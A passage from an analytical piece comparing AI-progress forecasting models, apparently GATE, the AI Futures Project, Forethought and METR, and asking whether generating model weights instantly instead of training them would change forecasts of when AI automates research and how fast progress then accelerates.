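| *GATE* | The same, inside a model of the economy | Human-level AI in 2034 | As a share of compute |
| AI Futures Project | Automates coding, then research taste | Automated coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland), as of April 2026 | Simulated training run since August 2026 |
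| Forethought | Does all research with fixed chips | About 60% chance of 3 years' progress in 1 | Inside the initial speed-up, plus a retraining variant |
| METR | Takes over a growing share of tasks, but never all | 99% of AI research automated in 2032 | No term for training time |

Generating an AI model's weights instantly, instead of training them, would do little to settle when AI will automate research. In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same forecasting model, and their forecasts differed by two years, while a frontier training run takes a few months. They disagree mainly about how quickly coding ability is growing and how much coding ability full automation requires.

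The forecasters also disagree about whether progress would keep accelerating without more chips. At first, it keeps accelerating in about 60% of Davidson and Houlden's simulations, in 38% of the AI Futures Project's when only research taste improves, and in none of Kwa's. Removing the main training run wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because it changes only how soon each improvement arrives.

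Reducing the compute that experiments need could matter more, because these models give compute so much weight. In Kwa's model, the exponent on compute, ζ, is about 0.7 in the middle of its range. If generated weights halved the compute needed for every experiment, that would be like doubling the number of chips, and research output would rise 1.6-fold (2^0.7). But progress would keep accelerating only if the compute needed kept falling. These models already count good AI-designed architectures as part of software progress, so adding them as a separate bonus would count the same gains twice.

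Faster model creation would most clearly affect the pace of progress just after full automation. If producing weights instantly sped up the whole process by a factor of 1.2, as in Davidson's central case, the chance of three years' progress in one year would rise from 60% to 67% under the steady-pace approximation, and the chance of ten years' progress from 17% to 24%. If automation arrived suddenly while training runs were still long, the factor could be about three. Three years' progress in one year would then be almost certain under these assumptions, and the chance of ten years' progress would be about 57%, provided software had that much room left to improve.
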